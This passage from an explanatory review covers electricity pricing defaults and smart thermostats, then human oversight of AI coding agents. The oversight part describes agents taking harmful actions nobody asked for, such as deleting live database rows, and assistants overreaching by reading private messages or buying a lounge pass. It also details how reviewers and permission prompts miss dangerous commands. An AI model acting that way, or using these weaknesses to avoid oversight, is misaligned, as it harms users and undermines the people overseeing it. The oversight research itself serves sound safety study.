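close to the 0.24 that Fowlie and colleagues get from their full model. Households that joined by choice cut 0.66. The calculation assumes that keen households respond equally strongly whether they sign up themselves or find themselves enrolled. If signing up made them keener, it understates what passive customers did.

The next table shows how the cuts changed between the two summers. The figures are in kilowatts per enrolled household, between 4 and 7 pm on the critical days.

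| Plan and summer | Joined by choice | Passive customers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical plan, 2012 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Critical plan, 2013 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Daily plan, 2012 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Daily plan, 2013 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

People who had chosen to join responded less in the second summer on both plans, much as savings shrank in many display trials. Passive customers on the critical plan responded more, and differences in weather can't easily explain why the two groups changed in opposite directions. After accounting for enrolment, automatic enrolment in the critical plan cut use per household by about twice as much as invitations did in the first summer, and about three times as much in the second. Fowlie and colleagues conclude that passive customers respond more as they gain experience, but their figures show this only for the critical plan.

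Passive customers seem to have relied on one-time changes. On ordinary working days, households on the critical plan had no financial reason to save in the late afternoon, since their price was slightly below the standard one. Yet passive customers cut their use by 0.09 kilowatts, more than a third of what they cut on critical days. For people who joined by choice, the share was less than a quarter. Fowlie and colleagues suggest that passive customers may have reprogrammed their thermostats for every afternoon, while those who had chosen to join adjusted more to each day's price.

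They also found that households whose bills had jumped by 20% in the first year cut much more in the second, perhaps because the bill had caught their attention. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern.

Most likely, so many people stayed because they had not thought about it much. Households that would gain from a plan were hardly more likely to be on one. Of those who left the critical plan, 48% would have paid less on it without changing their habits. Fowlie and colleagues estimate that an average household that kept its habits would have gained only about $3 to $14 over two years by working out which plan was better, so ignoring the question was reasonable. People may also have taken the default as a recommendation from a company they trusted. If so, more people would leave the default plan at a less popular utility.

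### A display and six expensive periods

In *Knowledge is (Less) Power* (2013), Jessoe and Rapson tested whether a display helps people respond to a temporary price rise. They recruited customers of a Connecticut utility and randomly assigned 130 households to higher prices, 100 to the same prices plus a display, and 207 to a control group. In July and August 2011, the price rose six times, for two or four hours each. Three times the utility gave a day's notice and added 50 cents per kilowatt hour, and three times it gave half an hour's notice and added $1.25. The researchers deducted the extra cost from a $100 credit, and each household kept the rest.

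Households without a display cut their use by 0 to 7% while the price was high, and those with one cut it by 8 to 22%, depending on how much notice they got and how the effect was estimated. Both groups responded more to a day's notice than to half an hour's, although the price rise was much smaller with a day's notice. People who are at work can't do much in half an hour.

With all six events combined, the gap between the two groups is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For each type of event separately, it is significant only at the much looser 15% level. The sample was small, and 28 of the 100 households assigned a display did not complete the trial, mostly because installation was hard to arrange. The larger estimates adjust for these households in the same way as the estimate of the installer effect does.

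The display does not seem to have worked by alerting people to price rises. The utility told both groups about each rise by phone, email or text. Among households that received the message, those with a display cut their electricity use more than those without, but the display made no detectable difference in households that had not received it.

Jessoe and Rapson think the display taught people which appliances used the most electricity. The utility installed the displays two to four months before the first price rise, and about 65% of the households that answered a survey question said they looked at them more than five times a week in the first month. Those who looked most often responded most to the higher prices, though people keen to save money may also have been more curious about the display.

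In this trial, the display was useful because it helped people decide what to turn off. Households got a message that electricity would be expensive from noon to four the next day, and they could see on the display, or had already learned from it, that turning off the air conditioner would save far more than turning off the lights. A household could ignore the screen for weeks and lose little, provided it remembered what it had learned or looked again when the message came.

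However, the survey question covered only the first month, so the study can't show whether people looked at the display during the price rises or relied on memory. The trial also had only six events in two months, so it can't show whether people would still respond after dozens more.

### Monitors and managers

Even a well-timed message needs somebody to act on it. Van Dam and colleagues distinguish between energy monitors, which give feedback and leave the decision to the user, and energy managers, which also help control when appliances run. A manager can work in the background, so it matters less if people stop noticing it. In 2010, they knew of no research that tested whether managers worked better than monitors.

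*Information versus Automation and Implications for Dynamic Pricing* (Bollinger and Hartmann, 2018) reports a trial from the following summer. A utility in the southern United States recruited volunteers and promised that nobody would pay more than they would have at the ordinary price. It then randomly assigned them to a control group or to a new price plan with a web page showing use and price, an in-home display, a thermostat that responded to the price automatically, or all three. Of the 2,210 households in the analysis, the 1,893 on a new plan paid 46 cents per kilowatt hour at critical times, while the 317 in the control group paid 8.4 to 9.7 cents at all times.

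Each household with the thermostat chose in advance how much comfort it would give up to save money, and the device then applied that choice automatically. The next table shows the average cut in kilowatts during critical hours for each technology under the two versions of the price plan. The control group used 3.7 kilowatts during those hours.

| Technology | Plan with a fixed peak price | Plan with a varying peak price |
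|---|---|---|
| Web page | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| In-home display | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Automatic thermostat | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| All three | 0.99 | 1.17 |

The automatic thermostat cut critical use by almost a third, two to four times as much as the display did, and the display was hardly better than the web page. This need not contradict the Connecticut result, because Jessoe and Rapson compared having a display with having no feedback at all, while every household on Bollinger and Hartmann's price plans had at least a web page.

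Adding the web page and display to the thermostat produced no extra savings. On the fixed plan, savings were slightly smaller than with the thermostat alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Bollinger and Hartmann suspect that people who saw more information overrode the thermostat more often.

They also asked whether households were responding to the price at the time or had changed their habits when they joined. They compared use at different prices under similar conditions. The control group's price did not move with demand, so they could use its consumption to measure how much electricity people wanted on a given afternoon. The price made a significant difference in 5 of 16 comparisons for homes with a display and in 15 of 16 for homes with an automatic thermostat. People with a display may have turned up the temperature setting once and left it, which saves electricity without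 further attention but gives the utility little extra help when a power station fails.

The thermostat cost $250, and Bollinger and Hartmann estimated that a household that already had the other devices gained $27 from it over the summer. At that rate it would take about nine years to pay for itself. The utility would gain more than $800 over the thermostat's lifetime by delaying new power stations, so it would have good reason to pay for the device.

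Large cuts at the peak do not guarantee a lower total. Homes with automatic thermostats used slightly more electricity at other times, probably because the air conditioner had to catch up. An ordinary week has 25 peak hours and 143 others, so the estimates for the thermostat imply a weekly saving of

25 × 0.856 − 143 × 0.032 = 16.8 kilowatt hours

on the fixed plan, or about 4% of the control group's use. On the varying plan they imply

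25 × 0.590 − 143 × 0.153 = −7.1 kilowatt hours,

which is an increase of about 2%. Neither total is precise, because the standard error for the off-peak hours alone is about 12 kilowatt hours a week. *Empowering Consumers Through Data and Smart Technology* (2016) likewise reports peak cuts of up to 48% in homes with smart thermostats, along with substantial shifting to other hours.

### Thermostats that people overrule

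Two Californian trials measured how a smart thermostat affects total energy use. For *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,385 households at malls, markets and festivals. They randomly offered half a free thermostat with professional installation, and 73% of those homes ended up with one. Residents could schedule temperatures for each day of the week and change them by phone. The thermostat also compared their settings with those of similar households.

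Engineers had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas. The researchers estimated that over 18 months the thermostat reduced electricity use by 0.09% and increased gas use by 1.7%, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The gas result is clearly incompatible with the prediction. Brandon and colleagues say their most detailed model also rules out the electricity prediction, but the published standard error doesn't support that. The 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of about 4% to an increase of about 4%, so it easily includes a saving of 1.3%.

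Thermostat logs from 372 homes, covering up to seven months, help explain the missing savings. The average schedule was in line with the US government's advice on saving energy, but people overrode their schedules about 1.7 times a day, usually with a setting that used more energy. Each override was temporary, so the efficient schedule resumed until someone overrode it again.

Brandon and colleagues reproduced the engineers' predictions by comparing the control group with only those thermostat owners who chose efficient settings. They warn that this comparison doesn't establish cause and effect, because people who choose efficient settings may differ in other ways.

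The engineers' forecasts also depended on an unrealistic baseline. Some of their models compared a perfectly programmed smart thermostat with an old one kept at the same temperature day and night, but many people turn down an old thermostat when they go to bed. The trials have no logs from the control homes, so they can't show how much of the shortfall came from overrides and how much from savings people were already making by hand.

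Overrides don't always undo automation. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* describes an experiment that encouraged randomly chosen owners of smart thermostats to switch on a feature that cuts air conditioning during the most expensive part of the afternoon. The feature let homes get warmer than households preferred, mainly where people were in during the day, but they seldom overrode it. The discomfort was small and lasted only for the afternoon, and the feature saved them money. The Californian thermostats, by contrast, had to save energy all year round, and the trials offered no special price for putting up with a colder living room.

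Default thermostat settings may be less likely to last than default price plans mainly because a thermostat setting can make people uncomfortable. People can easily ignore a number on a screen, but someone who feels cold will adjust the thermostat as readily after 500 days as on the first. People don't physically feel a price plan, and they get only one bill a month. In Sacramento, a reminder before the second summer led more of the automatically enrolled households to leave their plan, which suggests that some had stayed because they had forgotten about it.

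People who pay little attention stay on bad defaults as well as good ones. About two thirds of Sacramento households would have paid more on the daily plan if they had not changed when they used electricity, though usually by less than $10 a month. The plan was also poorly targeted. *Do Time-of-Use Prices Deliver Energy Savings at the Right Time?*, an article on the same company's later switch to time-of-use prices, points out that these prices apply every day, while the grid needs people to cut back on the hottest days. In the trial, almost all passive customers on the daily plan were still on it at the end, but they cut their use by no more on the critical days, which were generally the hottest (0.051 kilowatts), than on other working days (0.059 kilowatts).

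## Records of people reviewing AI agents over months

Most of the long records of people checking AI agents come from software development, because GitHub, a website for storing and discussing code, keeps a dated entry for every review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used these entries in *Habituation at the Gate* to follow 400 people who reviewed agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) during about seven months of 2025. As the reviewers gained experience, they approved more and wrote fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think the most likely cause is habituation under a growing workload, but improvements in the agents could have produced much the same pattern.

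### Seven months on GitHub

The entries come from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents, including GitHub Copilot and Devin, submitted to reasonably popular projects. It contains reviews by 2,494 people. The 400 in the study had each reviewed at least ten of the agents' pull requests, and together they wrote 11,429 reviews, about two thirds of the total.

Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% across all reviews, and from 30.5% to 36.6% with each reviewer weighted equally. The published spread implies a standard error of about 1.2 points for the second rise, so chance can't easily explain it.

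Chance can explain much of the variation in how reviewers changed, though. Yu and colleagues report that 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change. But the median reviewer wrote only 17 reviews, or eight or nine in each half. If a reviewer always had a one-in-three chance of approving, the difference between two halves that small would have a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 25. The record is good evidence that the group became more approving, but weak evidence of which reviewers did.

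On GitHub, a reviewer can approve, request changes or just leave comments, so an approval rate of 30% doesn't mean that reviewers turned down the other 70%. In the earliest tenth of each person's reviews, 27.9% were approvals, 11.2% requested changes and 60.9% only commented.

The approval rate is also a share of reviews, and a pull request can have several reviews. Someone who comments twice before approving each pull request has an approval rate of one in three, and someone who comments once has a rate of one in two, though both eventually approve every pull request. Part of the rise could therefore come from pull requests needing fewer rounds of discussion.

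### The first and last tenths

The headline figure comes from dividing the reviews into tenths, from each person's first to their last. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, a gain of 14.5 points. That is more than twice the gain between halves, but it describes much the same trend. The midpoints of the two halves are five tenths apart, while the first and last tenths are nine apart, so a steady rise of 14.5 points would appear between the halves as

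14.5 × 5 ÷ 9 = 8.1 points.

A more serious worry is that the last tenth might contain mostly heavy reviewers. If Yu and colleagues pooled everyone's reviews and sorted them by their number in each reviewer's sequence, only people with many reviews would appear at the end, and approval might rise there just because heavy reviewers approve more. Their description of the method doesn't rule this out.

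*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data by some of the same researchers, largely removes the worry. They divided each person's reviews into tenths, so that the same people appear in every tenth, and used only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews. They found a rise from 27.9% to 42.8%, and their figure for each tenth is within 0.6 points of the original one. Heavy reviewers still count for more, because someone with 200 reviews contributes 20 to each tenth and someone with 20 contributes two.

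### Did the agents improve?

The makers of the four main agents all updated them during 2025, so reviewers may have approved more because the code was better. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the date from the effect of experience, measured by the number of reviews a person had already written. Approvals became more likely with experience for 65% of reviewers, but with later dates for only 46%.

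This favours experience, but the two rise together for every reviewer, and 17 reviews are very few for telling them apart. Experience could also reflect real improvement in the agent's work, because people who give an agent tasks within one project learn what it does well and how to instruct it. The median size of the pull requests stayed flat, but they could still have become easier or more accurate.

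Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 pull requests that people had written in the same projects. In January 2025, approvals made up 37.8% of the reviews of human-written code and 30.7% of the reviews of agents' code. By June, the share for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the share for agents' code. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* describes the trend for human-written code as having no clear direction. Either way, reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone.

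That check can't show whether reviewers got used to agents or the agents got better, because either would affect approvals only for agents' code. If developers gave agents the easy tasks and kept the hard ones, approvals would rise for agents and fall for people even if reviewers read as carefully as before.

Bots almost certainly produced about one in six of the "human" pull requests in Yu and colleagues' comparison group. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, also used AIDev's sample of human-written pull requests. They removed 1,044 because agents or other bots had produced them, which left 5,574. Together these make 6,618, exactly the number in Yu and colleagues' group.

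More recent data suggest that coding agents can become noticeably more useful within months. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the AI company Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its own agent, Claude Code. The share of sessions that people spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, and success rates rose. Part of the fall reflects people using the agent for different work, since writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions. The data also begin after the GitHub record ends, so they make improvement in early 2025 more plausible but don't establish it.

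### Fewer comments and longer waits

Reviewers' comments on particular lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. The drop was concentrated among reviewers who became more approving. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely, and that fewer comments therefore suggest habituation.

This argument is weak because comments often point out problems, so better code would get more approvals and fewer comments even from someone who read every line.

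The comments that people still wrote hardly changed. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* reports that they averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last, with no steady change in vocabulary, technical detail or the share that asked for something specific. Reviewers who were commenting without much thought would probably have written vaguer comments. Each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than a random shuffle would produce, but that would also happen if people moved on to other parts of a project.

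Many comments on agents' work are instructions rather than evaluations. Duma and colleagues found that 28% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. An agent that needs less steering would therefore get fewer comments.

They also found that 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. But in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, the share was 29% for agents and 35% for people. A pull request with no recorded review may still have been read, since a project's owner can read a change and accept it without writing a review.

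The median time between the opening of a pull request and a person's review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. GitHub records when a pull request opens and when the review arrives, but not when the reviewer starts to read, so the increase doesn't show that people read more carefully. A pull request that opens at 6 p.m. and gets one minute of attention at 9 a.m. the next day has a review time of 15 hours. Yu and colleagues reasonably suggest a backlog as one explanation.

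### Three readings of the same record

Yu and colleagues give three possible explanations for the rise in approvals. The first is justified trust, in which reviewers approve more because experience has given them good reason to. The second is workload, in which reviewers would still read carefully if they had time, but too many pull requests arrive. The third is habituation, in which reviewers respond less to each request because so many similar ones have turned out to be harmless. Each explanation leads to different predictions about what happens when conditions change.

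| Reading | If the queue shrinks | If the agent gets worse | After a long break from reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Approvals stay high | Reviewers notice and approve less | Approvals stay high |
| Workload | Reviewers read more closely and find more problems | Reviewers miss much of the change while the queue is long | Reviewing improves only if the queue has shrunk |
| Habituation | Little changes, unless reviewers also see less repetition | Approvals stay high | Reviewers read closely at first, then less and less |

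Reviewers who are right to trust an agent may still catch a smaller share of its bad work. Suppose ten of every 100 pull requests are bad at first and the reviewer catches eight, so two get through. Later only two in 100 are bad, and the reviewer, who now reads faster, catches one. The detection rate has fallen from 80% to 50%, but half as many bad pull requests get through. That is a reasonable trade-off unless the ones that get through are much more harmful than before.

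More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person. The GitHub record and the other records below can't show which ones apply, because none of them includes an experiment that changed the queue, the agent or the break.

### When the queue doubled

The best evidence for workload comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

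Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without any comment roughly doubled. The company-wide figures fit this. Pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% of the total to 21%. If the 39% also held in early 2025, the number of commented pull requests per reviewer changed by a factor of

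3.1 × (21 ÷ 39) ÷ 1.5 = 1.1,

which is almost no change. It looks as if each reviewer had a roughly fixed capacity for detailed review, and approved the rest.

Reviewers did not write fewer commented reviews as they saw more AI-written code, which suggests that habituation was not the main cause. Nor did they approve AI-written code more readily than other code. After the mandate, AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author, in the same month and of similar size, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

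With only three reviews a month, a modest decline could be hard to see. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read carefully and found nothing wrong. Workload and experience rose together, so the company's records can't be used to separate their effects.

Reviewers report both workload problems and declining patience. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Compared with the time before AI-written code, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Over half agreed that they had less patience and focus for review, and one interviewee "no longer had patience to sit and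 read line by line".

These records come from people's memories rather than measurements, and only 9% of those invited took part. People who were fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond.

Fewer line-by-line comments may have a more favourable explanation. In the same survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions, such as whether a change was well designed or solved the right problem. Some interviewees relied on automated reviewers to catch small errors. Others said they had become stricter, because they could no longer judge from a colleague's good record how carefully that colleague had checked the AI's code.

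### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code has traditionally shown permission prompts by default, though users can switch on full auto-approve. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, so they may not have been giving up on oversight. People with around ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user.

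Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed how they supervise agents. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by rejecting a prompt. Once prompts are off, interrupting is the main way to stop it midway. A developer who lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong may be supervising it better than one who approves each action.

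The switch from prompts to auto-approve could raise the interruption rate all by itself, but it probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose experience has no other effect, and sessions of both kinds have the same number of turns. Then, for the average to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approve goes from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt in 1% of turns with prompts and 21% without them:

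0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9.

So large a difference seems unlikely. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic notes.

The most experienced users in this comparison may have differed from the others from the start, a problem that turned out not to matter much in the GitHub data. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. Reaching 750 sessions in that time takes about five a day, so the right-hand end of the curve describes very heavy users, some of whom may always have preferred auto-approve.

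Interruptions are also a poor measure of how well people catch dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and in another 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, classified these reasons.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an outside dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs, shows a flatter pattern. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. That rate was stable over the eight months of data, even as sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code grew from under 20% to over 50% of the total.

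This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because Baumann and colleagues tracked changes over calendar time rather than with each person's experience. They also found that users objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, whichever way they worked. These developers were early adopters who chose to record their sessions, so they may be more attentive than most.

### Prompts and plans

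Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the figures to explain why automatic checks would replace most prompts by default, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly.

The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that people don't approve everything an agent shows them. It is weaker evidence that they ignore prompts. A plan involves many choices a user could reasonably disagree with, and they may reject it only because they prefer a different library. Prompts are often for routine commands that nearly everyone would allow.

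Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93% in its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If the company calculated both figures the same way, the rejection rate fell by more than half, which could again mean either that the agents improved or that users became less attentive.

Many routine requests no longer prompt the user for approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any use of a programming language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

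The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts people still get. If people write rules mainly for commands they trust, the remaining prompts should be more doubtful than average, and careful reviewers should reject more of them. The people who would have rejected the fewest prompts may also have stopped seeing them altogether. The approval rate depends on who still gets prompts and which commands the prompts are about, as well as on how carefully people read them.

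### What got through

All these records show what people approved, and almost none shows which approvals were mistakes.

Software projects leave some traces of bad decisions. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both figures would probably have risen if reviewers had begun letting through many obvious faults. But they would not reflect a security hole that nobody has found yet, and the company may have used AI mainly for safer changes.

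Baumann and colleagues scanned code with Semgrep, a program that looks for known insecure patterns. It raised 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 added lines where the agent had written nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written everything. Users pushed back about as often in both kinds of session, so their corrections evidently didn't remove the difference. However, the scanner can raise false alarms, and people may let agents write more freely in projects where security matters less.

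Anthropic came closest to counting missed dangers. In May and June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with an automatic check.

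Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and the flagging may differ between the two groups. Suppose ten sessions of each kind involve serious harm, and the system flags 160 manual sessions but 420 automatic ones, perhaps because blocked commands are more likely to trigger a flag. The share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for automatic, even if the automatic check had prevented nothing. People also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have given the agent different work. Because standing rules are so common, some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions may also have run without anyone seeing a prompt.

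The published figures leave out the number of sessions flagged in each mode and the total number of sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurred overall. Even with those totals, measuring a detection rate would require seeded test cases, such as the dangerous command that Anthropic showed to 1,053 paid testers.

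## Controlled experiments on reviewers: what is missed, and how quickly attention falls

In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. They stopped 143 of these dangerous commands, or 13.6%.

A research vendor hired the testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage.

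Anthropic also ran the same commands through the classifier that now replaces most prompts in Claude Code by judging each action before it runs. The classifier stopped 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
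| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had done as well as they did overall. Some commands were probably hard for both the testers and the check to recognise. Letting testers veto whatever the check allowed would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. But these testers had to read every prompt, and someone who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better.

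Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions. A check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. This check evidently doesn't block everything, since the payroll company Gusto, a customer, found that about 10% of its sessions included a blocked action. But that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

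### Early and late in a session

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's detection rate stayed flat.

The fall is steep, but it explains few of the misses. If all the testers had done as well as the early ones, they would have missed about 874 commands instead of 910. Most of the problem was present near the start or developed within the first few prompts.

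Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. That comparison is fair if Anthropic chose the moment at random, but it says only that the command came partway through. The number of prompts also depends on the tester. If careful readers get through 30 prompts in a session and people who click without reading get through 100, only the second group would see a command after the fiftieth prompt. Detection would then appear to fall even if nobody's attention had changed.

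The 13.6% may also be too low for developers working on their own projects, because testers had none of their own code to lose and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in the environment could do harm. On the other hand, people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

### When bad actions are common

Other experiments have found much higher detection rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions. Seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

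The 34 participants who approved or denied every action blocked 60% of those seven. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

Seven of the 18 actions were bad, which is a very high share, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. The prompts described each action in plain language, which is easier to judge than a line of code. Some of the seven were not obviously bad. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would probably find helpful. Excluding that action, participants blocked 68% of the remaining bad actions.

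Faults are harder to find when the work looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent got one task right, made one mistake that the automatic tests caught, and made one that they missed. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

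In the first round, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent mistakes. The researchers then showed them how well their solutions had actually worked, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35. Feedback, practice or both may have helped, but the study had no group that practised without feedback.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the mistake, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide than confidence to whether they had found it, because they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

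A visible failure seemed to make people careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between.

That contrast is probably exaggerated. People fixed 39% of the silent mistakes that came before the visible one in a round. If a failure makes people careful and the effect wears off, they should return to roughly 39%, not drop to 9%. The 11 tasks came from only six people, who may have been weaker programmers or unlucky.

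### Rare targets

Bad actions made up more than a third of the items in Yan's experiment, and silent mistakes affected a third of the tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Both are much rarer in real use, and people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare.

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for tools among other overlapping objects in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, although they could look at each image for as long as they wanted.

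Part of the reason is that an item with a suspicious feature is less likely to be bad when bad items are rare. Suppose the feature appears in 90% of bad items and 5% of harmless ones. If half of 1,000 items are bad, 450 bad items and 25 harmless ones have the feature, so 95% of the items with it are bad. If only ten are bad, nine bad items and about 50 harmless ones have it, so only 15% of the items with it are bad. Reviewers can reasonably raise the alarm less readily in the second case, but they will then miss more of the bad items.

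Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts do the same at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They gave the cases fictitious names and records and kept them out of the official reports. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case.

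The researchers planted test cases in the radiologists' real work, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, which implies that the radiologists read roughly 7,000 other mammograms in the same period.

Radiologists at one practice missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in one laboratory session. They missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

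The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so the share of cancers was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation would have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic, where real patients seemed to be at stake. False alarms were also less common in the clinic, 20% against 27%, though that difference could be due to chance. The pattern fits the idea that people want stronger evidence before they report a problem when problems are rare.

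With 50 planted cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the clinic's miss rate runs from about 17% to 43%. Each radiologist saw only three or four of the planted cancers, which is too few to tell careful radiologists from careless ones.

Similar experiments on AI agents are harder to interpret when they use many bad items. A detection rate of 60% in a queue where two in five actions are bad may not predict the rate in a queue where one in a thousand is. In Evans and colleagues' study, raising prevalence from 1% to 50% cut misses by more than half, with the same images and some of the same readers.

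### Attention over two hours

A reviewer can also get worse at finding the same kind of target as time passes. Norman Mackworth studied this in 1948 because radar operators were missing faint signals late in their shifts. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, making one small jump every second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened twelve times in each half hour.

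They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second. After that the miss rate rose only slightly, to 28% in the last half hour. Psychologists call this early fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

A double jump is gone in a second, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between older vigilance experiments, in which signals come and go, and radiology, in which the radiologist decides when to move on to the next image. So the vigilance decrement better fits a developer who has switched off the prompts and is watching an agent's output scroll past. For someone answering prompts, a more likely problem is stopping before they have read enough.

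Mackworth's volunteers also did nothing but watch the dial, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task that every prompt interrupted. Reading each prompt carefully took time away from the work they thought they were there to do, which may be one reason they did badly so early.

### Three weeks of warnings

Many people review agents every day, and a single session can't show whether their attention recovers overnight. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, using computer security warnings, which have much in common with permission prompts.

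In the first experiment, 15 people spent half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five days while the researchers tracked their eyes. They saw each warning four times a day. Their eyes came to rest on about 9.1 points of a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth.

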